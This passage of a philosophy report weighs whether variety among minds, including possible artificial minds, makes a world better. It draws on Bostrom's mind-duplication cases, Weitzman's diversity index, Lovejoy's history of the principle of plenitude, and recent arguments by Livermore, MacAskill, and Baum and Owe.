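Duplication therefore looks like the better assumption, but it does not settle how much value each copy adds. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* separates Unification from the ethical claim that two identical streams are not twice as valuable as one. Someone could believe that there are a thousand happy streams and still think the thousandth adds less value than the first. They would then have to say whether the thousandth identical agony also matters less, and Bostrom's examples make that very hard to accept.

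### Between one mind and two

If Duplication is true, there must be some point at which copying a mind produces a second one. Bostrom looks for that point by imagining a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program.

1. The computer runs normally, and there is one stream of experience.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through every wire and component, dividing the computer into two halves.
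3. We put insulation along that plane, so no current can cross it.
4. We move the halves far apart, and now have two computers running the same program.

Imagining a plane can't create a mind, and neither can moving two machines that already work independently, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. The insulation doesn't change what either half actually does, because no current was crossing the plane. But before it was added, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards, the halves would respond separately to different inputs. Bostrom infers that the number of minds depends partly on what a system would do in other circumstances.

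We could also insulate the computer gradually. If we insulate one component at a time, small fragments of the stream of experience begin to exist twice, and the fragments grow until the whole stream does. The case is harder if we cover every component at once with a very thin sheet of insulation, which leaks at random, and then thicken it. No part of the experience is duplicated before any other, and there is no plausible point at which one mind becomes two. Bostrom suggests that there can be a fractional number of minds. A computer with unreliable parts that happened to run the program correctly might produce 0.85 of a mind. Its experience would feel no fainter than usual, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache. On the total view, 0.85 of a mind at level 80 would contribute 68.

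One could say instead that it is indeterminate whether such a system contains one mind or two. Bostrom thinks we could still adopt fractional numbers to make our ordinary concept of a mind more precise, since that concept developed without having to handle such cases.

Minds may also share parts. Sebo, in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk based on work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, distinguishes networked minds from combined minds. Networked minds have direct access to one another, as when one deposits an experience in another's memory instead of describing it. The Hogan twins may be an example. They are joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue between their brains, and they report seeing through each other's eyes. Octopuses may be another, since they have a central brain and a smaller one in each arm. Combined minds have some of the very same mental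 states, because they overlap or because one is made up of others. Sebo expects that artificial minds, if there are any, could be connected in these ways on a far larger scale.

When two minds share a single pleasure and both benefit from it, Sebo tentatively counts it once, then adds any further pleasure that either mind takes in having it. But counting shared states once seems unfair to people who share a pain, since two people feeling the same crushed hand is surely worse than one person feeling it. The answer may depend on how much of the experience they share. Two minds could share the taste of a food that one loves and the other detests, so that there is one sensation but also a separate pleasure and a separate displeasure. The two people with the crushed hand may likewise share a sensation but suffer separately. If two minds shared almost everything, there would be little left to count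 twice.

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by Danaher and Petersen, describes two ways individuals could merge. They might share beliefs, desires and intentions and reason as one, or they might share experiences. In this report's terms, the first affects how many agents there are and the second affects how many minds there are. A married couple or a company can come close to being a single agent although its members have quite separate experiences. Danaher and Petersen think both kinds of merging come in degrees, depending on how much the individuals share and for how long, with no sharp line between a society of individuals and a collective whose members are no longer distinct. For groups in between, there may be no exact number of minds.

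Counting minds is a bigger problem for some axiologies than for others. If two people at welfare level 80 gradually merge into one mind at level 160, and total welfare stays at 160 throughout, someone who accepts the total view doesn't need to know when two minds became one. But the average rises from 80 to 160. On a critical-level view with a level of 10, the value rises from 140 to 150, because we subtract the 10 only once after the merger. If it is indeterminate how many minds there are halfway through, then on the average and critical-level views it is also indeterminate how good the world is.

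### The number of kinds, balance and disparity

Variety is harder to measure than number. Baum and Owe start from a definition by the science policy researcher Andy Stirling, who holds that the diversity of a system depends on three things once we have sorted its elements into categories:

- Variety, in Stirling's narrow sense, is the number of categories.
- Balance is how evenly the elements are spread among the categories.
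- Disparity is how different the categories are from one another.

In this discussion, variety covers the number of kinds and their disparity, but not balance. World C, which has a billion people and a billion minds of a new kind, is perfectly balanced. If it had 1.98 billion people and 20 million of the new minds, it would have the same variety but much less balance. One common measure of balance is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between two kinds and about 0.08 bits for a 99-to-1 split. Baum and Owe mention that diversity can also be defined so that more balance means less diversity, because kinds with equal populations are alike in that respect.

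Measures based on categories have two further problems. First, they treat any two categories as equally different, so two species of ant count as just as diverse as an ant and a primate. Second, as Livermore (2024) observes in *Valuing Diversity*, people do not fall neatly into categories, and efforts to force them into groups have done great harm.

### Weitzman's index

One way around both problems comes from the economics of conservation. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, builds up a measure of diversity from the distances between pairs of objects. In its simplest form, a new object adds its distance from the nearest object already present. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, give the rule as a formula, which we can write as

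V(S with x added) = V(S) + the smallest distance from x to any member of S.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the distance between a human mind and a chimpanzee mind is 1, and the distance from each to an octopus mind is 5. We can set the value of the first mind to 0, because one mind alone has nothing to differ from.

| Mind added | Distance to its nearest neighbour | Running total |
|---|---|---|
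| Human | none | 0 |
| Chimpanzee | 1 | 1 |
| Octopus | 5 | 6 |
| Duplicate chimpanzee | 0 | 6 |
| New kind, at distance 8 from all the others | 8 | 14 |

On this index, the new kind adds more than all the others put together. A billion duplicate chimpanzees would add nothing to it, though they would raise a count of minds by a billion.

*What to Preserve?* (Weitzman 1993) applied the approach to the fifteen species of wild crane, using genetic distances. The hooded crane is only 7 units from the Eurasian crane, so by the simple rule its extinction would lower diversity by 7. The black crowned crane is 86 units from the grey crowned crane and at least 336 from every other species. Its extinction would therefore lower diversity by 86 if the grey crowned crane were still alive, but by 336 if that species had already died out.

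The index does not measure balance. A monoculture, meaning a world made up almost wholly of copies of one kind of life, scores as high as a world in which all the kinds flourish in equal numbers, provided it also contains a single specimen of every other kind. Anyone who objects to monocultures would have to measure balance as well.

### Does the order matter?

Livermore describes the index a little differently. We begin with any member of the group, then repeatedly add the remaining member nearest to those already chosen, and sum the distances. For the human, the chimpanzee and the octopus this also gives 6, but in general the total depends on the order in which we add the members. According to Nehring and Puppe, Weitzman noticed this and showed that the simple rule gives a unique answer only if, among any three members, the two greatest distances are equal. The human, chimpanzee and octopus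 meet this condition, since their distances are 1, 5 and 5. Distances back to a common ancestor on a family tree meet it too.

When three minds lie in a line, the order in which we add them can change the total. Let Q be halfway between P and R, at distance 1 from each, and let P and R be 2 apart. Adding them in the order P, Q, R gives 1 + 1 = 2, while the order P, R, Q gives 2 + 1 = 3. Livermore's procedure always gives 2. Weitzman's general recursion, which he proposed for cases like this, takes the largest total that any order can produce, so it gives 3. Livermore's description therefore matches Weitzman's measure only when the distances have the structure of a tree.

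Neither method is entirely satisfactory. Nehring and Puppe object that, under the general recursion, a newcomer can add more to a larger group than to a smaller one. In the example, R adds 1 if only Q exists, but 2 if P and Q both exist, and it is hard to see how P's presence could make R a greater addition. The fault in Livermore's procedure seems worse, because adding a new kind of mind can lower the score. Three minds at distance 2 from one another score 4. Adding a fourth at distance 1.2 from each of them lowers the score to 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, because the procedure then connects the other three through the newcomer.

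Nehring and Puppe prefer to list the features that matter, give each a weight, and add up the weights of all the features that at least one member of the group has. A newcomer then adds only the features that were missing, so it can never add more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. The method also shows why a tree can't always represent how species differ. Whales and rhinoceroses are mammals and sharks are not, and if that is the only shared feature that counts, the three species fit on a tree. If living in the ocean also counts, they no longer fit, because whales share one feature with rhinoceroses and another with sharks. The drawback is that the method can require much more information than measuring distances does. Ten kinds of mind have 45 distances between them, but they form 1,023 groups that might share some feature, and each group may need its own weight.

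Animal minds evolved, so a tree may be a fair approximation of how they differ. It would be a poor one for designed minds, because a designer could combine features from branches that separated hundreds of millions of years ago.

### Lives or experiences

Livermore holds that a world is better, other things being equal, if the experiences in it are more varied, so he needs a way to measure how much experiences, or the lives that contain them, differ. He imagines each experience as a point in a space with a great many dimensions, one for each respect in which experiences can differ. A life is a distribution over experiences, which records how much of the life consists of each. Two lives are far apart if their distributions are very different.

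Using lives rather than experiences as the unit can change the result. Livermore shows this with two worlds in which three people have experiences of three kinds, X, Y and Z, over three periods.

| | Left: Abe | Left: Betty | Left: Caleb | Right: Abe | Right: Betty | Right: Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1 | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Time 2 | Y | Y | Z | Y | Y | Y |
| Time 3 | Z | Y | Z | Z | Z | Z |

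Each world contains three Xs, three Ys and three Zs, and Livermore stipulates that welfare is equal too. If we compare experiences, the two worlds are equally varied, and both score 2 if X, Y and Z are all at distance 1 from each other. But if we compare lives, Right World scores 0 because its inhabitants all live the same life, while Left World contains three different lives.

To measure how different they are, we need a distance between distributions. Livermore suggests a symmetrical version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory that is zero when two distributions are identical. It does not work for this example as it stands, because the formula divides Abe's share of Z, which is a third, by Betty's, which is zero, so the distance between them is infinite. A cruder measure is the fraction of one life that we would have to replace to give it the same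 mix of experiences as another. By that measure, Abe is 1/3 away from both Betty and Caleb, who are 2/3 away from each other. So Abe is halfway between the others, as Q was between P and R, and the order matters again. Left World scores 2/3 by Livermore's procedure and 1 by Weitzman's general recursion.

Livermore prefers lives to experiences as the unit, because our experiences are so closely connected that it may be impossible to say where one stops and the next begins, whereas the boundary between one person's life and another's is clear. This holds for people today, but merging minds would not have such clear boundaries. Representing a life only by its mix of experiences also ignores their order. A life that begins in fear and ends in contentment would be at distance zero from one that begins in contentment and ends in fear, although most of us would consider them very different lives.

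If everybody in a world had every experience that a mind could have, in the same proportions, their lives would have no variety, even though no world could contain more kinds of experience. But if we compare only experiences, we miss what seems wrong with Right World, where three people live one life between them. Someone who thinks variety is valuable must therefore say what should vary, and people and their experiences are not the only candidates. Livermore notes that Abe, Betty and Caleb could be towns, and Weitzman leaves it open whether to measure diversity among individuals, species, communities or ecosystems.

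### Whether similarity is a fact

The distance between two minds is a matter of fact only after we have chosen a measure. Weitzman used genetic distances for the cranes primarily because scientists had already measured them, and he allowed that physical or behavioural differences could serve in principle. Minds can be compared in even more ways. An octopus may resemble us in solving puzzles, be nothing like us in how it senses its own body, and differ from us in ways we have no words for. To combine these comparisons into one distance, we have to decide how much each counts.

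Some theorists conclude that deciding how much a difference counts is a value judgement. Nehring and Puppe describe the weight of a feature as the value of having it realised, and they cite Stefan Baumgärtner's argument that measuring diversity presupposes some form of value judgement. Yampolskiy's example of minds that differ only in their favourite number seems to support this. We count them as one kind because the difference is trivial, and "trivial" sounds like an evaluation.

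However, it might mean only that favourite numbers explain very little. Chemists classify elements by atomic number rather than colour because atomic number explains far more about how an element behaves, and nobody thinks this is a moral judgement. It seems reasonable to hope that a developed science of minds would find a few facts about how a mind works that account for most of the rest. Those facts would then provide a natural measure of similarity. But we would still have to decide whether the differences that explain the most are the ones that make a world better, and we can't settle that scientifically.

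Despite this disagreement, many comparisons come out the same on almost any sensible measure. As Livermore says, the experiences of two horses are more alike than those of a horse and an octopus, and two American students have more in common with each other than with a Sumerian farmer of 2500 BCE. We could also stipulate that the new minds in world C differ from us on every plausible measure, and then ask whether C is better than B without choosing a measure.

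Choosing the measure to suit the conclusion is more dangerous. If we give weight only to features we already think are good, a more varied world will seem better because we have built the value into the measure. Weitzman avoids this for the cranes by keeping a bird's distinctiveness separate from its beauty or majesty, which people often have in mind when they speak of preserving diversity. But a neutral measure also counts differences that nobody would welcome. A mind that could feel an entirely new form of agony might be very different from every existing mind, and adding it would then raise the index a lot.

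## The older argument that a world with more kinds of being is better

Weitzman's index measures how much variety a world has, but it gives us no reason to want variety. For much of the history of European philosophy, the usual reason was theological. In *The Saturation View*, the philosopher William MacAskill notes that the idea that variety is valuable is an old one, and that a puzzle about creation did much to motivate it. We might expect a perfect creator to make only the best kind of being, so it is puzzling that slugs exist.

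In *The Great Chain of Being*, the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy (1936) traced what he called the principle of plenitude from ancient Greece to the Romantics. He used the name for several claims, including the factual claim that every kind of being that could exist does exist, and the value claim that the world is better the more things it contains. Only the value claim bears on whether new kinds of mind would be good. Someone could accept it and still agree with Aristotle that a possible thing need never exist.

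### Plato and Plotinus

In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the world. He is good, and a good being is never jealous, so he wants everything to be as like himself as possible. This is meant to explain why the world exists. Lovejoy also finds in the dialogue an answer to how many kinds of being there are. The craftsman is copying an eternal pattern that contains the forms of all living things, and nothing incomplete is beautiful. After making the immortal beings, he sees that the mortal ones are still missing and tells the lesser gods to make them.

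The story explains why the craftsman would not begrudge lesser beings their existence, but not why it is good that they exist. Lovejoy thinks Plato assumed this and also changed the meaning of "good". Elsewhere in Plato's work, a perfectly good thing is one that needs nothing outside itself, whereas in this story it is one that gives existence to other things.

Plotinus, who founded the Neoplatonist school in the third century, held that whatever is perfect overflows, as fire gives off heat and snow gives off cold. The most perfect thing produces something a little less perfect, which produces something less perfect again, until every possible grade of being exists. He compared people who complain about the lower grades to someone who criticises a painter because some of the colours are not beautiful, or a tragedy because it includes slaves and peasants as well as heroes, even though removing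 the low characters would make the play worse.

These comparisons are more useful than the theory of overflowing, because they give a reason to want the lesser things. But they don't support plenitude. A playwright who included every possible character would write a bad play, and the peasant improves the tragedy through his part in it, not merely by being unlike the heroes. To defend slugs in this way, we would have to show that they contribute something to the whole.

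Plotinus gave a different defence of the existence of prey, arguing that it is better for animals to be eaten than never to have existed. This may be true, but it is an argument for more animals, not for more kinds. In the eighteenth century, the essayist Joseph Addison confused the two when he praised God for making many species, because if God had made only one, the others would have missed the happiness of existing. But God could have made more animals of that one species, and they would have enjoyed existing instead.

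### An angel and a stone

In passages that Lovejoy quotes, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argues for variety itself. He reasons that creatures exist to resemble God, but that no single kind can resemble him fully, because what is one simple thing in God can appear in creatures only in many separate forms. A range of kinds therefore resembles God better than any one kind does. Aquinas adds that the good of a species is greater than the good of an individual, so a new species improves the universe more than another member of an existing one does.

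Aquinas illustrated this by comparing two angels with an angel and a stone. An angel is better than a stone, but he denied that two angels must therefore be better than one angel and one stone. Baum and Owe quote only this cautious claim. Aquinas went further and said that "two natures are better than one only", which makes the angel and the stone the better pair. (The example sits awkwardly with the rest of his theology, since he also held that no two angels belong to the same species.)

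This is a much stronger claim than that world C is better than world B, because the new minds in C are as well off as the people they replace, whereas a stone has no welfare. To see how much Aquinas was willing to give up for variety, suppose an angel is worth 100, a stone is worth 1, and each kind in a world adds a fixed bonus. Two angels are then worth 200 plus one bonus, and an angel and a stone are worth 101 plus two bonuses. The mixed pair is better only if the bonus is more than 99.

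If we set the bonus for each kind at 100, ten angels of one kind are worth 1,000 plus 100, or 1,100. Eleven stones, each of a different kind, are worth 11 plus 1,100, or 1,111, so we get the strange result that the stones are better than the angels. Aquinas could reply that kinds of stone differ too little to earn a full bonus each, or that each additional kind adds less than the one before. Both replies are sensible, but they go beyond the simple thought that two natures are better than one. They require a theory of how much each new nature is worth, which Aquinas did not provide.

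The same remark about angels helped prompt theories such as Hurka's variable-value view. Those theories can explain why a second angel adds less value than the first, but they don't explain on their own why a stone should add any.

Aquinas never claimed that God had made every possible kind. A God who had to create everything possible would not be free, and the subject was dangerous. In the previous century, Peter Abelard had argued that God could not have made anything other than what he did make, and Bernard of Clairvaux accused him of heresy for his related teaching that God ought not to prevent evils. Aquinas held that the universe could not be better than it is, given the things in it, but that God could have made a better universe by adding other things. Lovejoy calls this a contradiction, but the two claims seem compatible, since the best arrangement of some things can be worse than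 the best arrangement of those things and others. But if God could always have added something more, there may be no best possible world.

### A thousand Virgils

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that we live in the best possible world. He accepted that some possible kinds never exist, because not all kinds can exist together. As Lovejoy reconstructs his view, the possible kinds compete for existence, and the actual world is the combination that contains the most kinds. Leibniz also used this idea to explain why the laws of nature are simple. A God who used complicated laws would be like a builder who used round stones, which leave more space empty than they fill. In the *Monadology* he described perfection as the greatest possible variety with the greatest possible order.

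Leibniz applied this view even to crocodiles, which use up matter and space that could have gone to human beings. If a human is much more perfect than a crocodile, a world with only humans would seem better. Leibniz sometimes wrote as though more perfect kinds had a stronger claim to exist, but Lovejoy argues that in practice he gave every kind an equal claim, because otherwise he couldn't have justified the crocodiles. Leibniz was sure that God cares more about a man than about a lion, but he wasn't sure that God would prefer one man to the entire species of lions.

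Leibniz's most attractive argument is in the *Theodicy* (1710), where he says that multiplying one thing, however noble, is a kind of poverty. Midas was less rich when he had only gold. Nobody would think it reasonable to own a thousand finely bound copies of Virgil, to eat nothing but partridge, or to smash all the china so as to drink only from golden cups.

We can accept these examples and still doubt that they apply to minds. A second copy of Virgil has no instrumental value because its owner can already read the first, and partridge every night bores the person eating it. But a mind does not exist for someone else's use. If a thousand happy minds are exactly alike, the thousandth enjoys its life as much as the first, and none of them need ever be bored. The library example also does not show how much quality we should give up for variety. Lovejoy remarks that critics of the period would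 hardly have agreed that one copy of Virgil and the worst epic ever written are worth more than two copies of Virgil.

### Which premises need God

Defenders of God's goodness often relied, more or less openly, on an argument of this form:

1. God is perfectly good and powerful, so he made the best possible world.
2. The world contains many kinds of being, most of them far from the best.
3. So a world with many kinds, including inferior ones, is better than a world with only the best kind.

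Leibniz admitted that he couldn't show in detail why a world without sin or suffering would be worse than ours, and said we must infer it from the fact that God chose this one. The argument fails without God, because the existence of a kind of being is no evidence that it improves the world.

A second argument, which we can extract from Aquinas, does not depend on God:

1. Each kind of being has some good that no other kind has.
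2. Other things equal, a world is better if it contains a wider range of goods.
3. So, other things equal, a world with more kinds of being is better.

Aquinas defended the idea that a wider range of creatures is better by appealing to their likeness to God. A secular defender needs another reason, or must treat the idea as a basic judgement about value. One possible reason is that no single life can contain every good. An animal that enjoys being alone can't also have the pleasures of living in a herd, so a world needs more than one kind of creature to contain both. But this shows only that a wide range of goods requires many kinds of creature. Someone who accepts the total view can agree and still think that only the amount of good matters.

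To reach the factual claim that every kind of being that can exist alongside the others does exist, we have to bring God back into the argument and add the premise that a perfect creator makes the best world it can.

### What the principle lets in

William King, an archbishop who wrote on the origin of evil in 1702, used plenitude to explain why predators exist. He conceded that God could have made lions without claws and vipers without venom, but they would have been different species, and the world would have lacked the ones we have. Lovejoy draws the paradoxical conclusion that, on this view, whether it is desirable for a thing to exist has nothing to do with how excellent it is. Spinoza had earlier given a similar explanation of why God did not make all human beings rational. God, he said, had enough material to create everything from the highest grade of perfection to the lowest.

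Plotinus answered the objection that plenitude makes bad things welcome by saying that evil is only a lack of good, so even the lowest grade of being is somewhat good. This may be plausible for stones, which merely lack what angels have, but it is very implausible for agony. If a kind of mind that felt only pain were possible, plenitude implies that a world without it would have a gap. When Baum and Owe imagine people in excruciating pain, they tentatively prefer that everyone suffer the same type of pain rather than different types, though they don't trust their intuitions here very much. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about similar cases.

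The version without God counts only distinctive goods, which rules out a mind that feels only pain but not a creature with one unique pleasure and an otherwise dreadful life. To rule out that creature too, we have to add the qualification "other things equal", and then the argument can no longer justify the actual world, where other things are very far from equal.

The argument also has no natural stopping point. If every possible kind should exist, then so should Yampolskiy's infinitely many minds that differ only in their favourite number. Many writers similarly believed that nature leaves no gaps, so that there must be an intermediate kind between any two. Lovejoy points out that this conflicts with the desire for variety. In a world without gaps, things would hardly differ from their neighbours, so making kinds as different as possible would leave many gaps. If the number of kinds is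 fixed, a measure based on distance, such as Weitzman's, gives a higher score to the world with gaps.

The main tension Lovejoy found was between two ideas of goodness. In the first, God is complete in himself, and the best thing a person can do is turn away from the world and contemplate him. In the second, God's goodness lies in creating, and the best thing a person can do is enjoy the variety of creation and add to it. Medieval thinkers believed in both but mostly lived by the first. In the early nineteenth century, Friedrich Schelling argued that a God who was already perfect would have had no reason to create so many other things, since he could only have descended to something lower.

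This conflict disappears for a secular philosopher, who has no perfect God to reconcile with the world. But the two ideals in Leibniz's phrase, variety and order, could also compete, and his secular successors had to say how they fit together.

### Moore, Brentano and Chisholm

If the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, worlds B and C must be equally good, because each contains two billion lives at the same level. G. E. Moore rejected this premise in *Principia Ethica*, arguing that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. In his view, a beautiful object that nobody sees has little or no value, and the same is true of consciousness by itself, but being conscious of a beautiful object is one of the best things there is.

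Moore also held that a part keeps the same intrinsic value whatever whole it belongs to. A defender of variety can therefore say that the two billion lives in C are worth exactly what the lives in B are worth, and that C has some further value as a whole, without claiming that a happy life is worth less because there are others like it. Moore's principle allows this view, but it is equally compatible with the view that uniformity adds value and B is better.

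Franz Brentano, a philosopher of the generation before Moore, and Roderick Chisholm, who revived Brentano's work in the twentieth century, made a more definite claim. They held that, other things equal, it is better to combine two dissimilar goods than two similar ones. Chisholm's example involves two identical paintings and a piece of music, all equally good to contemplate. On their view, it is better to contemplate a painting and then the music than one painting and then its duplicate.

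This principle avoids the worst results of plenitude. It applies only to goods, so a new form of agony does not count as an improvement. It also requires the two dissimilar goods to be as good as the two similar ones, so it does not favour the stone over the second angel. It implies nothing about how many kinds there should be in total. But it does not settle what to do when variety and quality conflict, as they usually do.

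It is also unclear whether the principle applies to worlds B and C. In Chisholm's example, one person experiences the paintings and music, and might be bored by the duplicate, although we are supposed to set that aside. But the two halves of C's population never meet, and no one experiences both kinds of life. We therefore have to decide whether two goods are combined just by existing in the same world.

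### Unity in diversity

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a thing has intrinsic value to the degree that it is organically unified, which depends on how diverse its materials are and how tightly they are unified. A great painting unifies very different elements, whereas a blank canvas has no elements to unify and a canvas covered in random splashes has diversity without unity. Nozick thought the same idea could explain why we value animals more highly than rocks.

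On this theory, a world's value depends on both its diversity and its unity. A crude model multiplies a score for each. A world with a diversity of 3 and a unity of 0.9 scores 2.7. If adding more kinds raises its diversity to 10 but lowers its unity to 0.2, the score falls to 2. A monoculture also scores low, because it has hardly any diversity, however unified it is. So this theory gives a reason to add new kinds and also a reason to stop, whereas plenitude gives only a reason to add them.

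The philosopher Katie McShane makes a similar argument against the idea that more biodiversity is always better. She imagines a world with so many kinds of thing, all so different from one another, that it has hardly any unity, cohesion or integrity. Baum and Owe reply that the problem with this world is instrumental. Adding too many species to an ecosystem stops it from functioning, which harms the living things in it.

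We can test their reply by supposing that the ecosystem doesn't break down, and that every creature in McShane's world flourishes in its own sealed enclosure as well as it would have anywhere else. If we no longer see anything wrong, Baum and Owe are right. If the world still seems worse than a smaller one whose inhabitants belong together, then unity matters for its own sake, as Nozick thought. Intuitions probably differ, but it is hard to feel strongly that a world of flourishing creatures is defective because they have too little to do with one another.

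Nozick's theory also has trouble with things that are unified for a bad purpose. An efficient prison camp can bring very different people and tasks together under a single plan, and its efficiency makes it worse. Unity seems to improve a whole only when its purpose or its parts are already good. That condition brings the theory closer to those of Brentano and Chisholm, who started with goods.

World C keeps the two halves of its population apart, which removes one of the most obvious ways they could form a unified whole. If unity requires contact, C has more diversity than B but perhaps no more organic unity, so on this theory it might not be better than B. If two kinds of mind can be unified just by living under the same laws of nature, as Leibniz might have said, C could still be better, but then McShane's world of sealed enclosures would be unified too.

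## Whether variety among minds is good in itself

Brentano, Chisholm and Nozick left it unclear whether world C is better than world B, because C's two populations never meet. A more direct approach is to describe two worlds that differ in variety, keep everything else as equal as possible, and ask which is better. Livermore, MacAskill, and Baum and Owe have all done this recently and concluded that variety in itself makes a world better, though they disagree about how much it matters.

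### Copied Colonies

Livermore imagines an advanced society that sends huge vessels to settle other solar systems. Each vessel orbits a star and becomes a permanent home for about a million people. The vessels carry frozen embryos, and robots raise the first generation. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits one set of a million embryos into identical twins, so every vessel has the same founders. Under the Unique Plan, each vessel has different founders. Copying embryos is much easier, so the Identical Plan allows more colonies and more people with lives worth living, but the colonies stay extremely similar even over very long periods.

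Livermore sets aside the practical reasons to prefer the Unique Plan by assumption. Different populations might provide insurance against disaster, so he supposes that the Identical Plan's additional colonies more than make up for this. The colonists might think less of their own projects if they knew that near-copies elsewhere were doing the same things, so he supposes that they don't care. He also measures welfare by people's pleasures or their actual preferences, which rules out the reply that the colonists ought to care and that their lives go worse whether they mind or not. Total welfare is then higher under the Identical Plan, and he asks whether that plan is worse in any way that matters morally.

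Those who think it is worse may share Livermore's view that more varied experiences make a world better. He calls this view heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". Homic welfarism, from the Greek for "same", is the view that variety of experience doesn't affect how good a world is. Livermore compares the heteric view with egalitarianism. Egalitarians care how evenly welfare is spread among people, whether or not those people mind inequality, and heteric welfarists care how widely it is spread across kinds of experience. On the heteric view, only beings with experiences count, so a variety of rocks or genomes has no value for its own sake.

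The question about the two plans is only whether variety counts for something. Suppose the Identical Plan produces 1,000 colonies and the Unique Plan 900. Someone who thinks the copying is a pity, but still chooses the Identical Plan for the sake of the extra hundred million people, gives variety some weight and is therefore a heteric welfarist.

But if variety is more than a tiebreaker, we must sometimes accept worse lives to get more of it. Livermore describes a Small World of 100,000 people with extremely fulfilling lives, and a Small Wild World of the same size, where lives are extraordinarily varied but barely worth living. A heteric welfarist who gave variety enough weight would prefer the second. Livermore suggests that so few people might not be able to differ enough for variety to outweigh their worse lives, but he admits that a larger population might.

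### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and people differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, interests and talents. Hardly anyone has a near-duplicate, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and has the same life history. MacAskill finds Homogeneity impoverished and concludes that, other things being equal, a world with many kinds of excellent life is better than an equally large world that repeats a single kind.

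Other things are not equal in his example, though, because Homogeneity has higher total and average welfare and no inequality. Standard axiologies therefore rank it above Variety. Suppose each world has a billion people, and average welfare is 95 in Variety and 100 in Homogeneity. If a world's value is its total welfare plus the value of its variety, Variety can be better only if its variety is worth more than five billion units of welfare, or five per person. Someone who thinks variety is worth less than that could still accept MacAskill's principle and prefer Variety if the averages were the same.

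MacAskill supports the intuition with another case. Imagine a moment of falling in love, or of creative insight, so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary happy life for it. The same resources could produce a very slightly better moment, so the world consists of that better moment, repeated almost endlessly, and the first one never happens. This feels like a tremendous loss to MacAskill.

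The case is moving, but it supports less than he needs. If our regret is that something wonderful never happened, having it happen once would be enough, and the rest of the world could still be a monoculture.

### A capsule, a box and a genie

Baum and Owe begin with a version of Moore's isolation test. The universe is about to end, and humanity can save only the contents of one space capsule, which will then exist alone for ever. Given a choice between three cups and a set containing a cup, a ball and a shoe, they would send the mixed set, although nobody will ever see or use it. They note that these objects might be valuable as humanity's last relics, much as Napoleon's hat is valuable because it was his. So they replace them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, about which we know only that they differ from one another and can exist nowhere else. They would still choose one of each,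 and would hope for one of each if a random process made the selection.

Baum and Owe then put three people in the capsule, each with a quality of life that doesn't depend on what the others are like. This case is very close to world C, and they prefer the more varied group. They apply the same view to an example from Patrick Shin, who thinks it would be absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of bank robbers or their hostages. If bank robbers were the only people we could save, and their lives would go equally well, Baum and Owe would rather save a racially mixed gang.

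When nothing else is at stake, even the faintest preference decides the capsule test, so the test could detect a value without showing that it is large. It may also detect only a preference for variety in general. Livermore would see no value in a varied set of cups or blarghs, because they have no experiences. If we prefer variety among minds for the same reason that we prefer it among household objects, our preference has little to do with minds.

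Baum and Owe think that, on balance, more variety is better. To test whether there can be too much, they imagine a box that makes its contents as varied as possible without changing anything else. If humanity went in, for example, everyone might come out speaking one shared language and a second language that nobody else knew. They are somewhat drawn to a moderate amount of variety, but suspect that this comes from the practical costs of too much variety, from aesthetic taste, or from the difficulty of imagining anything so complex.

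Yet given room for 100 objects, they would choose 80 to 90 kinds rather than 100, so that some kinds had more members than others and the whole had a more complex pattern. They call this preference tentative, and it seems at least as likely to be aesthetic as the preference they distrust.

Finally, a genie offers to rearrange the universe into whatever configuration is morally best. If only welfare mattered, that might be one small pattern of matter repeated everywhere. Baum and Owe disagree about this case. One would use variety only to break ties between otherwise equally good universes, while the other would give up a little welfare for variety. If the genie would otherwise maximise welfare, the first would have to choose Homogeneity over Variety, and the second would do the same unless the difference in welfare was small. MacAskill's verdict is therefore controversial even among people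 who are confident that variety has value. Preferring C to B is much easier, because it doesn't require giving up any welfare.

### Whether other people agree

These are all the authors' own judgements. Baum and Owe expect their judgements to be fairly typical, and Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* claims that most people would overwhelmingly prefer a varied future to a future of copies, but neither cites a survey on the question. MacAskill says that some of his readers think Homogeneity is the best possible future. He is commissioning research, but it is about lives in which great joy and great suffering almost cancel out.

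There is more evidence about species. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified, opens by mentioning the intrinsic value of biological diversity. Baum and Owe cite psychological research that also finds support for the idea. But people who say they value biodiversity may value something other than variety. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1986 that variety can't explain why some environmentalists care so much about every extinction, because losing a few species out of a great many makes little difference to variety.

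Neil Levy made the same argument about cultures in 2002. He imagined an assimilation machine that painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority, such as the Inuit, into members of the dominant culture. They may well be better off, but it still seems bad that their culture disappears. Levy thinks the loss of variety is too small to explain why it seems bad, because so many other cultures remain.

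Baum and Owe reply that Sober and Levy show only that variety isn't the only thing with intrinsic value. That is correct, but Sober and Levy's argument also weakens the evidence that variety has intrinsic value, because we may care about tigers or the Inuit for themselves and not for the variety they add. Weitzman's work on cranes suggests a way to tell. Someone who values variety should regret the loss of the black crowned crane far more than the loss of the hooded crane, which has a very close relative. Someone who regrets both losses equally seems to value each species separately.

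Livermore thinks that if variety of experience is valuable, the extinction of the Neanderthals and Denisovans was a grave loss, because they probably experienced the world very differently from us.

Few people value variety of every kind. Sahotra Sarkar points out that a rich population becomes more varied if some of its members are poor. Baum and Owe reply that this is variety in amounts, whereas people who value variety usually mean variety of types, and that poverty is bad mainly because of its effects. If a rich family and a poor family would be just as happy as two rich ones, the mixed pair is not obviously worse. Moral variety is a harder case because anyone confident in their own moral views must regard most of it as error, and a more relevant one because new kinds of mind might have strange values.

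### One perfect moment, repeated for ever

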